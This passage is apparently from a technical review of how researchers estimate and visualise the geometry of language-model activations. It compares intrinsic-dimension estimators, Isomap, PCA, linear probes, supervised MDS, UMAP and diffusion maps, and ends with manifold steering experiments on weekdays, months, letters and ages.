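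Robinson and colleagues give two arguments that irregularities persist. The first is that longer prompts can't remove them. If T is the space that tokens come from, a prompt of w tokens is a point in the product space Tʷ. According to a lemma in the paper, if X and X × Y are manifolds, so is Y. This would mean that if T isn't a manifold, Tʷ and Tʷ⁺¹ can't both be manifolds. The lemma is false in general, because in the 1950s R. H. Bing found a space that isn't a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma does hold when the irregularities are branches or changes of dimension, which are the ones that matter here. But Tʷ contains the prompts before the model has computed anything from them.

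The second argument is a theorem about the model's output. Let ℓ be the number of coordinates in an embedding vector, w the length of the context window, and d the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain T. If we collect m output tokens, with

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

then a generic transformer maps Tʷ into its output by a homeomorphism onto the image, so any branch or crossing in Tʷ is still there. For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the median dimension at smaller radii is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 would need 1,038, but its context window holds 1,024. Llemma also fails the condition, and Pythia meets it. With the dimensions estimated at larger radii, all four models meet it, so the verdict for two of them depends on estimates that are hard to believe.

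The theorem has limited bearing on Isomap. It covers only generic transformers, and training could produce an exceptional one. A homeomorphism also doesn't preserve size or shape, so a later layer could shrink an irregularity until noise hides it, or straighten a sharp bend that the test had flagged. Most importantly, the homeomorphism requires many outputs taken together. If T has 48 dimensions, the space of Mistral's full-length prompts has almost 200,000, so no homeomorphic copy of it fits into a single activation with 4,096 coordinates.

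The paper also predicts that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but it doesn't test this. A simple experiment would be to replace flagged tokens with unflagged synonyms and measure how much the responses change.

Some evidence suggests that the embedding table and later activations have different shapes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimates a dimension for a model's embedding table from how quickly the number of pairs within a given distance grows as that distance increases. The estimate is far lower than for random vectors, and it differs from the dimensions of the paths that hidden states follow as the model generates text.

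In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) accepts the negative result for the embedding table but proposes that activations from the first layer onwards lie on a smooth, connected manifold. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated dimension was 1–3% of the number of coordinates, and curvature estimates were consistent with a smooth manifold. These measurements don't distinguish Mabrok's proposal from separate clusters or a branching curve, which could also have low estimated dimension and little curvature at most points.

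*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) responds to the embedding results with a weaker assumption, that a smooth manifold approximates the data in every sufficiently small semantic neighbourhood. This allows the dimension to vary between neighbourhoods, but "sufficiently small" needs a definite size, because a neighbourhood that contains a single token satisfies the assumption automatically.

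### Estimates of intrinsic dimension across layers

Researchers have often estimated the dimension of later activations, usually from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/d on an evenly sampled manifold of dimension d. This formula restates the volume-growth rule, since in high dimensions a ball needs to grow only slightly to contain the next point.

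Estimates of intrinsic dimension are usually small. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates, and *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports about 20 to 25 for the activations of two Llama models reasoning step by step. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) finds that, on ordinary Wikipedia text, the estimate peaks in the middle layers of every model tested. Researchers have often interpreted such a peak as a stage at which the model forms abstractions.

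Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension of a network's representations can't rise from one layer to the next. This is because almost every component of a network is a Lipschitz map, meaning it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a surface into a curve, but not the reverse. The result also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds. Yet estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers of both language and vision models, so the estimators can't be tracking the true dimension.

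The true dimension is also trivial for language models. Their vocabulary is finite, so all prompts of a given length produce a finite set of activations, which has dimension zero.

To find out what the estimates track, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and the estimate upwards. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, the estimate is 10.5. Adding 1 to both raises it to 20.5. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how widely the variance spreads over perpendicular directions. This suggests that an apparent peak in dimension may be a peak in the spread of variance.

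The theorem concerns the limit of very small distances, so estimates made at larger distances can still be useful. Suppose a sheet is a thousandth of a unit thick and a layer stretches that thickness a thousandfold. The sheet's dimension is 3 before and after, but with a typical sample the estimate would rise from about 2 to about 3. Such an estimate describes how many directions of variation are visible at a particular scale, so the scale should be reported with it.

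The choice of words in the sample can affect the estimated dimension more than the size of the network does. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension at first, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the team used 25 different words of each type, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

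They then kept the sample at N = 10,000 activations and varied the number of different nouns, n, from 1 to 10,000, so each noun appeared N/n times, always at the end of a different passage. Activations for the same word mostly cluster together. If the estimator uses the k nearest neighbours and k is smaller than N/n, it measures how activations for one word vary between contexts. If k is larger, it starts to measure how different words are arranged. The switch should begin at n = N/k, or about 78 nouns for k = 128. This prediction matched the results at every k from 16 to 512, with no fitted constants.

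Clusters like these could split Isomap's weekday graph into seven pieces. Counting the points inside a growing ball around one activation would reveal them. With 20 activations per day, the count would rise to 20, stay there until the ball reached the next cluster, and then rise again. In the GPT-2 experiment on years, the graph was connected at k = 10. If each year had more than ten activations, no year can have formed a completely separate cluster, at least in the sparse autoencoder's version of the activations.

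The clusters are tighter in some layers than in others. Osman and colleagues found that nearly all of a point's closest neighbours came from the same word in the early and middle layers, but by the final layer the share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 for samples with many different nouns. The gaps between words may close in later layers, so a result from one layer isn't enough to establish whether a model's activations form clusters.

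### A game-playing agent with varying dimension

A natural replacement for a manifold is a stratified space, a set made of manifolds that may have different dimensions. The wire through the ball is an example. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) defines a stratified space as a union of manifolds that may intersect, and notes that the union can have zero reach if they do. Near a crossing, a point can be equally close to two of the manifolds, no matter how close it is to the union.

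In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) looked for such a space in a small transformer trained by reinforcement learning. The agent moves around a room collecting two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. The network turns each 84 × 84 pixel image of the room into a vector with 256 entries. The team recorded about 4,500 of these vectors over 250 games and estimated the dimension at each one from the distances to its 50th to 90th nearest neighbours.

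Most dimension estimates were between 6 and 21, in four groups. Low estimates tended to come from the start of a game, when there were few spotlights, and high ones from crowded scenes. This makes sense because each added spotlight has its own position, which can vary. A set of images with one spotlight should therefore have a different dimension from a set with two, even before a network processes them.

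An estimate based on the 50th to 90th neighbours has a standard error of about 16%, so a true dimension of 8 could easily produce estimates in both the lowest group (6 to 8) and the next (9 to 10). Sampling error can't explain the difference between 7 and 18, but that difference does depend on the scale, since using a fixed range of radii instead gave estimates up to 45.

In four of the eight growth curves that Curry and colleagues plotted, the slope fell and then rose, which is inconsistent with a fibre bundle. They judged these changes by eye rather than with a significance test. Uneven density could also explain the changes, because consecutive frames of a game are similar and the agent spends more time in some situations than others.

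They also tracked the dimension through two games. It spiked around the time the agent collected a coin, and when the agent seemed to be choosing between a coin and an escape route. They suggest that different strategies occupy different manifolds, which meet at these decisions. Two games are too few to support this interpretation, especially as the number of spotlights changes at the same time.

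The claim that the space is stratified is weak. Curry and his co-authors argue that for almost any growth curve with whole-number slopes, there is a stratified space that produces it, and they construct one by gluing half-balls of different dimensions end to end. So counting points could almost never refute the hypothesis that the space is stratified. Like the manifold hypothesis, it needs bounds, such as a limit on the number of pieces.

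### Fractal belief states

For some small transformers, theory predicts that the activations will form a shape that isn't a manifold. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, a hidden Markov model that moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of the tokens A, B and C at each step.

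The best way to predict the next token is to keep track of how probable each hidden state is. Let η be the list of the three probabilities, called the belief state, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. Each token applies a different map, which sends the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating the three maps in every possible order produces copies within copies, so the belief states form a fractal.

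Shai and his co-authors used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The regression found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. Because the regression was fitted to the correct belief states, it could have imposed the pattern, so the team ran two checks. Fitting it on 20% of the data gave the same fractal in the other 80%, and shuffling the belief states made all the predictions collapse to the centre of the triangle. These controls are convincing for what the plane contains, but they don't establish the shape of the whole cloud in 64 dimensions, which is what Isomap would receive.

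A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has only 36 belief states, so in theory the activations should form 36 separate points. The team found this arrangement only after joining the activations from all layers into one vector, so a sample from one layer could miss it altogether. Distances between the points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

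*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds two different fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. The one in the final layer matches the belief states, but the one immediately after the attention step doesn't, because attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens instead of applying the exact update.

There is much less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents among groups of SAE directions. Several directions can form a triangle because each covers part of one variable, even if they don't represent a mixture of beliefs. The paper reports only one group for which both prediction and intervention supported a genuine belief state. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model's activations form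 a fractal in this way.

### What Isomap returns for other shapes

Methods like Isomap fit a smooth structure to any data they receive, even data that don't lie on a manifold, rather than "error out", as Robinson and colleagues put it. The result then depends on how the data's shape departs from a manifold.

**Branches.** In the earlier example, three points surround a centre, each one unit from the centre and two units from the other two points. The matrix B in classical MDS has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. With two coordinates, Isomap draws a Y with the correct distances between the tips but arms that are 15% too long, so the branching is easy to see. A star with m arms of equal length needs m − 1 coordinates. Someone choosing the dimension from these distances would therefore conclude that a star with ten arms has nine dimensions, although each arm is one-dimensional.

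Isomap's first coordinate can hide a branch in the representation. Suppose a model represents the years 1900 to 1969 along one strand, which then splits into two shorter strands for later years, one for politics and one for sport. The first coordinate would follow the long strand and lay the two short ones on top of each other, so it would order the years well but not show the split.

When activations form separate clusters, the neighbor graph can split into pieces with infinite distances between them. MDS can't use infinite distances, so scikit-learn prints a warning and links every pair of pieces by the shortest available edge. With seven weekday clusters, it would add 21 edges, including direct links between opposite days. The graph distances between clusters would then be close to straight-line distances, and the plot would look much like PCA's. The days could still appear in a ring,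 with no points between them.

**Mixed dimensions.** Isomap gives every point the same number of coordinates, even when parts of the data have different dimensions. Suppose a thread 20 units long is attached to a ball of radius 1, with equal numbers of points on each. The thread accounts for nearly all the variance, so one coordinate fits the graph distances well, and adding more barely reduces the residual variance. With one coordinate, the ball is flattened into a short segment at the end of a line and loses two of its three dimensions.

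The Sierpinski triangle is a fractal made by removing the middle quarter of a triangle, then the middle quarter of each remaining triangle, and so on. If its sides have length 1, the straight-line distance from a corner of the largest hole to the middle of the hole's opposite side is 0.43, but the shortest path between those points within the fractal is 0.75. Isomap therefore makes the hole too wide, as it does on the Swiss roll with a hole, and it also widens smaller holes wherever the graph is fine enough to resolve them.

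Replacing straight-line distance with distance along a path, as Isomap does, would be a mistake for belief states, because their straight-line distance already has a meaning. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that contexts must give similar predictions about the future if their predictive vectors, a generalised form of belief state, are close together. Two belief states on opposite sides of a hole can therefore give similar predictions even though no short path of belief states connects them. Isomap would place these two states far apart, while a linear projection would keep them close together.

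## What Isomap adds to linear and supervised methods

For an ordinary curve, the choice between Isomap and a linear method is closer than it is for belief states, and it depends on what the simpler methods already show. The main candidates differ in what they need and what they return:

| Method | Needs | Returns | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Activations | Positions along the directions of greatest spread | Variables with little spread |
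| Linear probe | Activations, labels | One direction that predicts the label | Values that need a second direction |
| Supervised MDS | Activations, labels, a proposed shape | The linear projection closest to that shape, with a score | Shapes nobody proposed |
| Isomap | Activations, a neighbourhood size | Coordinates that match graph distances | Long distances, if the graph has false edges |
| Diffusion maps | Activations, a neighbourhood size | Smooth functions on the graph | Even spacing |
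| UMAP | Activations, a neighbourhood size | A map that keeps neighbours together | Distances between far-apart points |

### A variable on three quarters of a circle

Suppose a network represents the years 1900, 1910 and so on up to 1990 as points on a circle of radius 1, spaced 30 degrees apart. The points cover an arc of 270 degrees, leaving a gap of 90 degrees between 1990 and 1900. 1900 is at −135 degrees and 1990 is at 135 degrees, measured from the middle of the arc.

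No single direction can keep these years in order, because the arc spans more than 180 degrees. The projection of a point at angle a onto a direction at angle b is cos(a − b), which switches between rising and falling every 180 degrees. The table shows the first five years, and the other five mirror them.

| Year | First PCA coordinate | Second PCA coordinate | Year predicted by the best linear probe | Isomap coordinate |
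|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −0.71 | −0.90 | 1920 | −2.33 |
| 1910 | −0.97 | −0.45 | 1912 | −1.81 |
| 1920 | −0.97 | 0.07 | 1912 | −1.29 |
| 1930 | −0.71 | 0.51 | 1920 | −0.78 |
| 1940 | −0.26 | 0.77 | 1936 | −0.26 |

The probe doesn't distinguish 1900 from 1930, and it predicts an earlier year for 1910 than for 1900. Its predictions still correlate at 0.92 with the true years, so someone who looked only at the correlation would probably call the variable linear.

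Plotting both PCA coordinates solves the problem, because all ten years appear in order along an arc and the angle around the circle's centre gives the year exactly. With a neighbourhood radius between 0.52 and 1, Isomap joins only consecutive years and returns ten evenly spaced points on a line. It does this without labels, and nobody has to notice the arc or fit a circle to it.

That is a modest gain, and it comes with a risk. With scikit-learn's default of five neighbours, the graph links 1900 directly to 1990, and the distance between them falls from 4.66 to 1.41. The timeline becomes a loop. PCA has no setting that can go wrong in this way. (With one point for every year instead of every tenth, five neighbours would be fine.)

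Isomap is more useful when the curve bends through more dimensions than a plot can show. In the earlier example with a Gaussian kernel 10 years wide, the first two principal components capture only about half of the variance. A two-dimensional plot of them can therefore put distant years close together, while Isomap would still arrange the years along a line.

### Reading a curve with labels

Linear probes do well on many real variables. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found that a linear map could recover the variable from the residual stream in every task and model it studied, although the manifolds were curved. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component explained more than 90% of the variance in the middle and late layers. These curves bend so little that straightening them with Isomap would hardly change the coordinates.

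The bracket result also shows that training a probe on labels can give misleading results. The probe partly learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth, and it failed on characters left out of its training data. Isomap doesn't use labels, but it would have a similar problem if the activations clustered by character.

Several linear probes together can represent a curve that a single probe can't. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trains a classifier with a separate direction for each of nine values, from 300 to 700, of a mean that the model has to infer. Interpolating between the directions for 300 and 400 gives a direction for 350 without retraining. On the three-quarter circle, if each year's direction points at that year's position, every activation scores highest on the correct year. The classifier's output doesn't include the order or spacing of the values, though. Recovering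 these requires comparing the directions with each other, which again raises the question of how to measure distance along the arc.

### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the search for a shape into a comparison between named candidates. The method works as follows:

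1. Choose a shape by writing down the distance it implies between any two labels. For labels y between 0 and 1 on a circle, this is 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.
2. Apply classical MDS to these distances to get an ideal position for every label.
3. Use regression to find the linear map W that sends each activation as close as possible to its ideal position.
4. On activations held out from the regression, calculate the stress S = Σ(|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ², where dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance.

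The reported score is −log S, so higher is better. A map that sent everything to one spot would score 0, and a score of 2.5 means the typical error is about 29% of the typical distance. If the shape is a line, the method is an ordinary linear probe. Isomap runs MDS on distances between activations, whereas this method applies MDS only to the labels and doesn't use the activations until its third step.

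The team tested seven shapes: a line, a half circle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a ring of discrete steps, and separate clusters at equal distances. They used eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt describes three people doing something at different times and contains a question about which of them fits a condition, such as being first. The table gives the winning shape for each task and the range of winning scores.

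| Task | Most frequent winner | Models in which it won | Winning scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which date came first | Circle | 7 of 8 | 2.12–3.27 |
| Which date is in a given season | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.05–8.50 |
| Which date is in a warm or cold month | Clusters | 4 of 8 | 6.02–7.55 |
| Which activity ends first | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 2.72–3.39 |
| Who was born first, given historical events | Half circle | 6 of 8 | 1.10–2.64 |
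| Which habit is most frequent | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 3.44–3.93 |
| Who acted last, given clock times | Circle | 7 of 8 | 1.14–1.51 |
| Who acted in a given part of the day | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.18–8.80 |

The agreement between models is impressive, and so is how the shape depends on the task. The same dates form a circle when the model has to order them and clusters when it has to sort them by season. Shuffling the labels in the duration task lowered the score of a straight-line fit from between 2.17 and 2.60 to about 0.5, so the regression doesn't create the structure.

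The choice between shapes is less certain. In most tasks, the top-ranked shape did about as well as those ranked second to fourth until Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times. Resampling can make a tiny difference statistically significant without making it larger. The top-ranked shape can also fit poorly. For clock times, the circle came first even though they say they couldn't recover a well-organised shape at the end of the prompt. They point out that every shape fits equally well when there are only two groups, as with warm and cold months. They also warn that the logarithmic lines may reflect the durations they chose, which were spaced roughly logarithmically.

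A more basic limit is that the method looks for a shape in a linear projection of the activations. If we apply it to the ten years on three quarters of a circle, a linear map reproduces 85% of the variance of the ideal line, 88% for the full circle and 95% for the half circle. The half circle fits best because the map can squash the arc, and the true shape isn't among the candidates. A curve that winds through many dimensions can match even more shapes, since one projection of it may be close to a line and another close to a circle. The team takes near-ties as a sign that models may hold several representations at once, but one curve with many projections would also produce them.

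They also fitted the positions of cities in three models. A sphere scored between 2.14 and 2.29, and a flat map between 1.77 and 1.95. Distances over the surface of the globe scored between these, at 1.98 to 2.12. This order is expected if the activations contained a globe, because a linear projection can show a globe but can't unroll it.

### Methods that keep only neighbours

UMAP and t-SNE, the most popular ways to draw high-dimensional data, place points on a page by pulling neighbours together and pushing other pairs apart. Huguet, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Heat Diffusion Perspective on Geodesic Preserving Dimensionality Reduction* that these methods preserve affinities (how strongly two points count as neighbours) but not distances of any kind. In their test, both methods broke a Swiss roll into clusters that the data didn't contain.

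According to *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, UMAP prioritizes local distances over long ones, can produce apparent structure from noise in small samples, and makes approximations that may affect results with fewer than 500 points. A century of yearly centroids has only 100 points, and a year of dates has at most 366. An empty space between two groups of years on a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the activations. Meila and Zhang describe how repulsion exaggerates such gaps when few edges connect two dense regions.

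Diffusion maps follow random walks on the neighbourhood graph and treat two points as close if walks from both tend to end up in the same places. This averages over many routes, so one false edge should distort the result less than in Isomap, where any shortest path can use it. Diffusion maps also use a sparse matrix, while Isomap stores a distance for every pair of points, which takes about 80 gigabytes for 100,000 activations.

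Using the smoothest functions on the graph as coordinates distorts the spacing between points. For ten points in a chain with equal edges, the smoothest non-constant function has the value cos(π(j − ½)/10) at point j. It keeps the points in order, but the gap at each end is less than a third of the gap in the middle. The next smoothest function is cos(2π(j − ½)/10), and plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe described earlier, although the chain is straight. Isomap spaces the same ten points evenly along a single dimension.

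Diffusion does contain the distances in another form. If we release heat at x and measure the amount h that has reached y after a short time t, then by a theorem of Varadhan,

−4t log h → d(x, y)² as t → 0,

where d is the geodesic distance. On a straight line, −4t log h is exactly d² + 2t log(4πt), and the second term vanishes as t shrinks. Huguet and colleagues build a dissimilarity from this formula and pass it to MDS, much as Isomap does with graph distances. The user has to choose t instead of trusting the shortest path. A small t is closer to the theorem but can leave the graph disconnected, while a larger one smooths out noise.

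PCA is often sufficient, even where researchers prefer UMAP for visualization. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses UMAP to plot sensitivity measurements for individual tokens, rather than activations. Its appendix reports that two principal components explain 98% of the variance and align with the two main axes of the UMAP plot.

### Isomap as a baseline for symmetry discovery

In *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, Onur Efe and Arkadas Ozakin ran Isomap, UMAP and their own method on data with a known answer. Their method assumes that the data come from a hidden space in which shifting everything sideways leaves the statistics unchanged, and it trains a network to find that shift.

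In the first test, they shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in the same way for every image. Isomap treated each pixel as a data point and had to work out where it belonged from how it varied across the images. In the second, they used about 1,100 recordings of 110 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse that was looking at stripes in six orientations. Isomap reduced each recording to two coordinates, and the angle around the centre served as its estimate of the orientation. The scores are correlations with the truth:

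| Test | Isomap | UMAP | Symmetry discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 15 × 15 images | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.995 |
| Shuffled 27 × 27 images | 0.611 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Mouse visual cortex | 0.551 | 0.347 | 0.851 |

Isomap's scores are, if anything, too high. On the mouse data, Efe and Ozakin tried k = 5, 15, 30 and 50 and reported the highest correlation with the true orientations. They tuned Isomap the same way on the images, and UMAP on both datasets. A researcher who didn't know the orientations couldn't have chosen k this way. The tuning favours the baselines, which makes the win for symmetry discovery more convincing, but it means 0.551 isn't what Isomap achieves without labels.

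The winning method also benefited from assuming that the hidden space is a rectangle or a torus (a circle, in one dimension). For the mouse data, its output was also restricted to the simplest wave around a circle. Orientation is cyclic, so the assumption was correct, and it let the method ignore variation caused by the mouse's movement or alertness, which Isomap cannot do. Training the winning method took 41 hours on the smaller images and 132 hours on the larger ones.

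Assuming a symmetry could also help with dates or weekdays. It would be risky for years, because the gaps between recent years are wider in GPT-2 small, and a method that assumes uniform spacing might smooth out that difference.

### Comparing networks without coordinates

Isomap's last step causes many of its problems, including distorting loops and widening holes. Hessian eigenmaps avoids widening holes by using only local information. Some questions can be answered without Isomap's last step.

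*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* matches the activations of two networks that process the same data. Hanlin Yu, Marco Fumero and their co-authors choose some inputs as anchors and describe every other activation by a list of its distances to them. If the match between the two networks' manifolds is an isometry, the lists are the same even when the networks use completely different directions. The distances come from the decoder method described earlier, which adds up changes in the output along a straight line between two activations. They are therefore upper bounds on geodesic distances, and Yu and co-authors expect them to be less accurate where the space is strongly curved.

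For image models such as ResNet-50 and DINOv2, which have no decoder, the team trained a small network on top to tell individual images apart. They used an image's list of distances in one model to search for the same image in another. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct image's position in the search results. On five image collections, lists based on cosine similarity scored 0.07 to 0.22, and the new lists scored 0.31 to 0.57.

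The result depends heavily on what the added network learns. Training it to recognise classes instead of individual images made retrieval worse than with cosine similarity on three of the five collections. That version did better at a different task, running one model's classifier on another model's activations, where it beat cosine similarity on four collections. On the fifth, ImageNet, cosine similarity was more accurate (0.549 against 0.501). Some of the gain in retrieval may come from the extra training and not from measuring distance along a path. Comparing straight-line distances between the added network's outputs would separate the two effects.

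Someone studying how language models represent years could apply the idea using ordinary graph distances. They could measure the distance from each year to 1900, 1950 and 1999 in two models, then compare the two sets of distances up to a constant factor. This would test whether the models space the century similarly, without requiring MDS or a theory of what the spacing should be.

### When a simpler method is enough

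Most of the evidence favours starting with linear methods. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that many features are close enough to linear over a useful range to justify these methods, although almost certainly not all features are linear. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that a Qwen model represents numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single direction. For emotions, Isomap beat classical MDS only when both were limited to one coordinate.

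Failures of linear methods are also easier to detect. A probe that hasn't learned the variable predicts poorly on new data, and a researcher can check its direction in an afternoon. Isomap has no equivalent test. Meila and Zhang note that cross-validation, the usual way to choose a setting by testing on held-out data, doesn't work for unsupervised manifold learning because there is no target to predict. If researchers use labels to choose k, as with the mouse recordings, supervised MDS is the more transparent choice because they state their hypothesis explicitly and can measure the error on held-out points.

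The main reason to use Isomap is to find shapes that nobody has thought to propose. Other tools can help with part of this search. Bhalla and colleagues group SAE directions by how they activate together, without using labels. Their procedure recovered the groups they already knew for colours, days and temperature, and also found new geometric structures. But it only groups the directions, so someone still has to work out what varies along the resulting shape.

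The best example so far is the wider spacing of recent years in GPT-2 small, which graph distances revealed before anyone had proposed a matching scale. Supervised MDS with its seven standard shapes would have missed this. Its logarithmic line spreads out the smallest labels, so if the labels count up from 1900, it puts the widest gaps between the earliest years. Adding log(2019 − year) to the list would fix that, but a researcher would need to see the distances first to know to add it.

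## Whether models use the recovered geometry

The methods compared so far only describe activations. A network could arrange years perfectly along a curve without the arrangement affecting its output. The order might arise because words from the same period appear in similar texts, while later layers treat each year as a separate item. An analyst can compute a decodable structure from the activations, but the model uses that structure only if changing it changes the output in the way the structure predicts.

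Testing whether a model uses the recovered geometry requires intervening on its activations. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activation at one layer, and runs the remaining layers on the replacement. If the replacement lies one day further around the weekday loop and the answer changes from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", the later layers depend on position around the loop. Researchers call this steering. The usual version, linear steering, moves the activation in a straight line.

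### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues tested four kinds of question in Llama-3.1-8B, with answers that are weekdays, months, letters or ages. An example of the last is "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" For each kind, they built two curves:

1. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and used PCA to reduce it to 64 numbers.
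2. They averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer.
3. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through these centroids. It closes into a loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.
4. They fitted a second spline in the same way to the model's output probabilities, with one entry for each possible answer and one for all other tokens.

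They measured length along the second curve with the Hellinger distance between lists of probabilities p and q, |√p − √q|/√2, where the square root applies to each entry. The distance is 0 for identical lists, 1 for lists that don't overlap, and 0.45 for (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

| Answers | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
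|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Unlike Isomap, which has to find the order of the points and the shape of the curve from a neighbourhood graph, this procedure uses labels to determine the centroids and, for letters and ages, their order. For weekdays and months, the order comes from the angle around the first two principal components. The researchers choose whether the curve closes. A spline is smooth whatever lies between the centroids, so the method assumes smoothness instead of testing it, but a spline that follows the labels can't contain a short circuit.

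### Why the two curves might agree

As with the years in GPT-2 small, a high correlation is weak evidence about individual gaps. The output curve may also be evenly spaced for a reason unrelated to age. If the model is nearly certain of every answer, the outputs for any two ages hardly overlap, and the shortest curve between them has a length of about 1.11 whether the ages are 30 and 31 or 30 and 80. The length of the whole curve then depends only on how many labels lie along it, so a list of unrelated words in an arbitrary order would give the same result.

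The low correlation for straight-line distances has a similar cause. Straight-line distances between activations probably level off for ages far apart, while the length of the output curve keeps growing. The direct Hellinger distance between two outputs also levels off, since it can't exceed 1, so it would be fairer to compare straight-line activation distances with that.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an article by the same team, stresses that the two geometries "need not align at all". That is true of an arbitrary layer, but layer 28 is only a few layers from the output, and the remaining layers compute a smooth function, so nearby activations should give similar probabilities. The blog post *Single Token Geometry 04* objects that the team observed an approximate isometry without explaining why it should exist, and that the splines are traces of the model's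 computation, not the manifold that produces them. Both objections are fair, but the post's own explanation relies on a rival theory, "Deep Manifold", and offers no experiment that would favour that theory over the simpler explanation from smoothness.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that either curve is isometric to time or age, because both could be stretched in the same places.

### Steering along the curve and across it

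The steering experiments provide better evidence because they change the activations. For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer's centroid to the other's in 50 steps, along the spline or in a straight line, and recorded the output at each step.

Along the spline, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more probable than any day. This might happen because the midpoint is not much closer to any single day than to the rest. If the centroids were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 to 1.22 from the seven centroids.

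The team measured how natural the outputs were by their Bhattacharyya distance from the output curve. For two lists of probabilities p and q, this distance is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when the lists are identical. At each of the 50 steps, the team took the distance from the output to the nearest point on the curve. They then summed these distances, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

| Answers | Along the spline | Straight line |
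|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line scores about 2.8 times worse on average. The difference for weekdays is small in absolute terms. Dividing by 50 gives an average distance of 0.007 along the spline and 0.019 along the straight line, or overlaps Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of 0.99 and 0.98. For ages, the overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76.

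These results are good evidence that the later layers respond to where the activation lies among the centroids, but weaker evidence for a continuous curve. The spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids by construction. If each centroid makes the model answer with its own day, the days will appear in order whatever lies between the centroids. A chain of straight segments from each centroid to the next would also produce the days in order, but the team compared the spline only with a single straight line from start to finish. The experiment therefore can't rule out Gupta and colleagues' view that the weekday loop is seven separate states.

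The smooth transitions could also come from averaging, because each reported path is the mean over 16 prompts. If each prompt switched abruptly from Tuesday to Wednesday at a different step, the mean would still change gradually. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards a natural one, and that steering works by pushing activations from one basin into another. If so, outputs would jump abruptly at the basin boundaries on either path. Plotting each prompt separately would show whether they do.

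### What each method replaces

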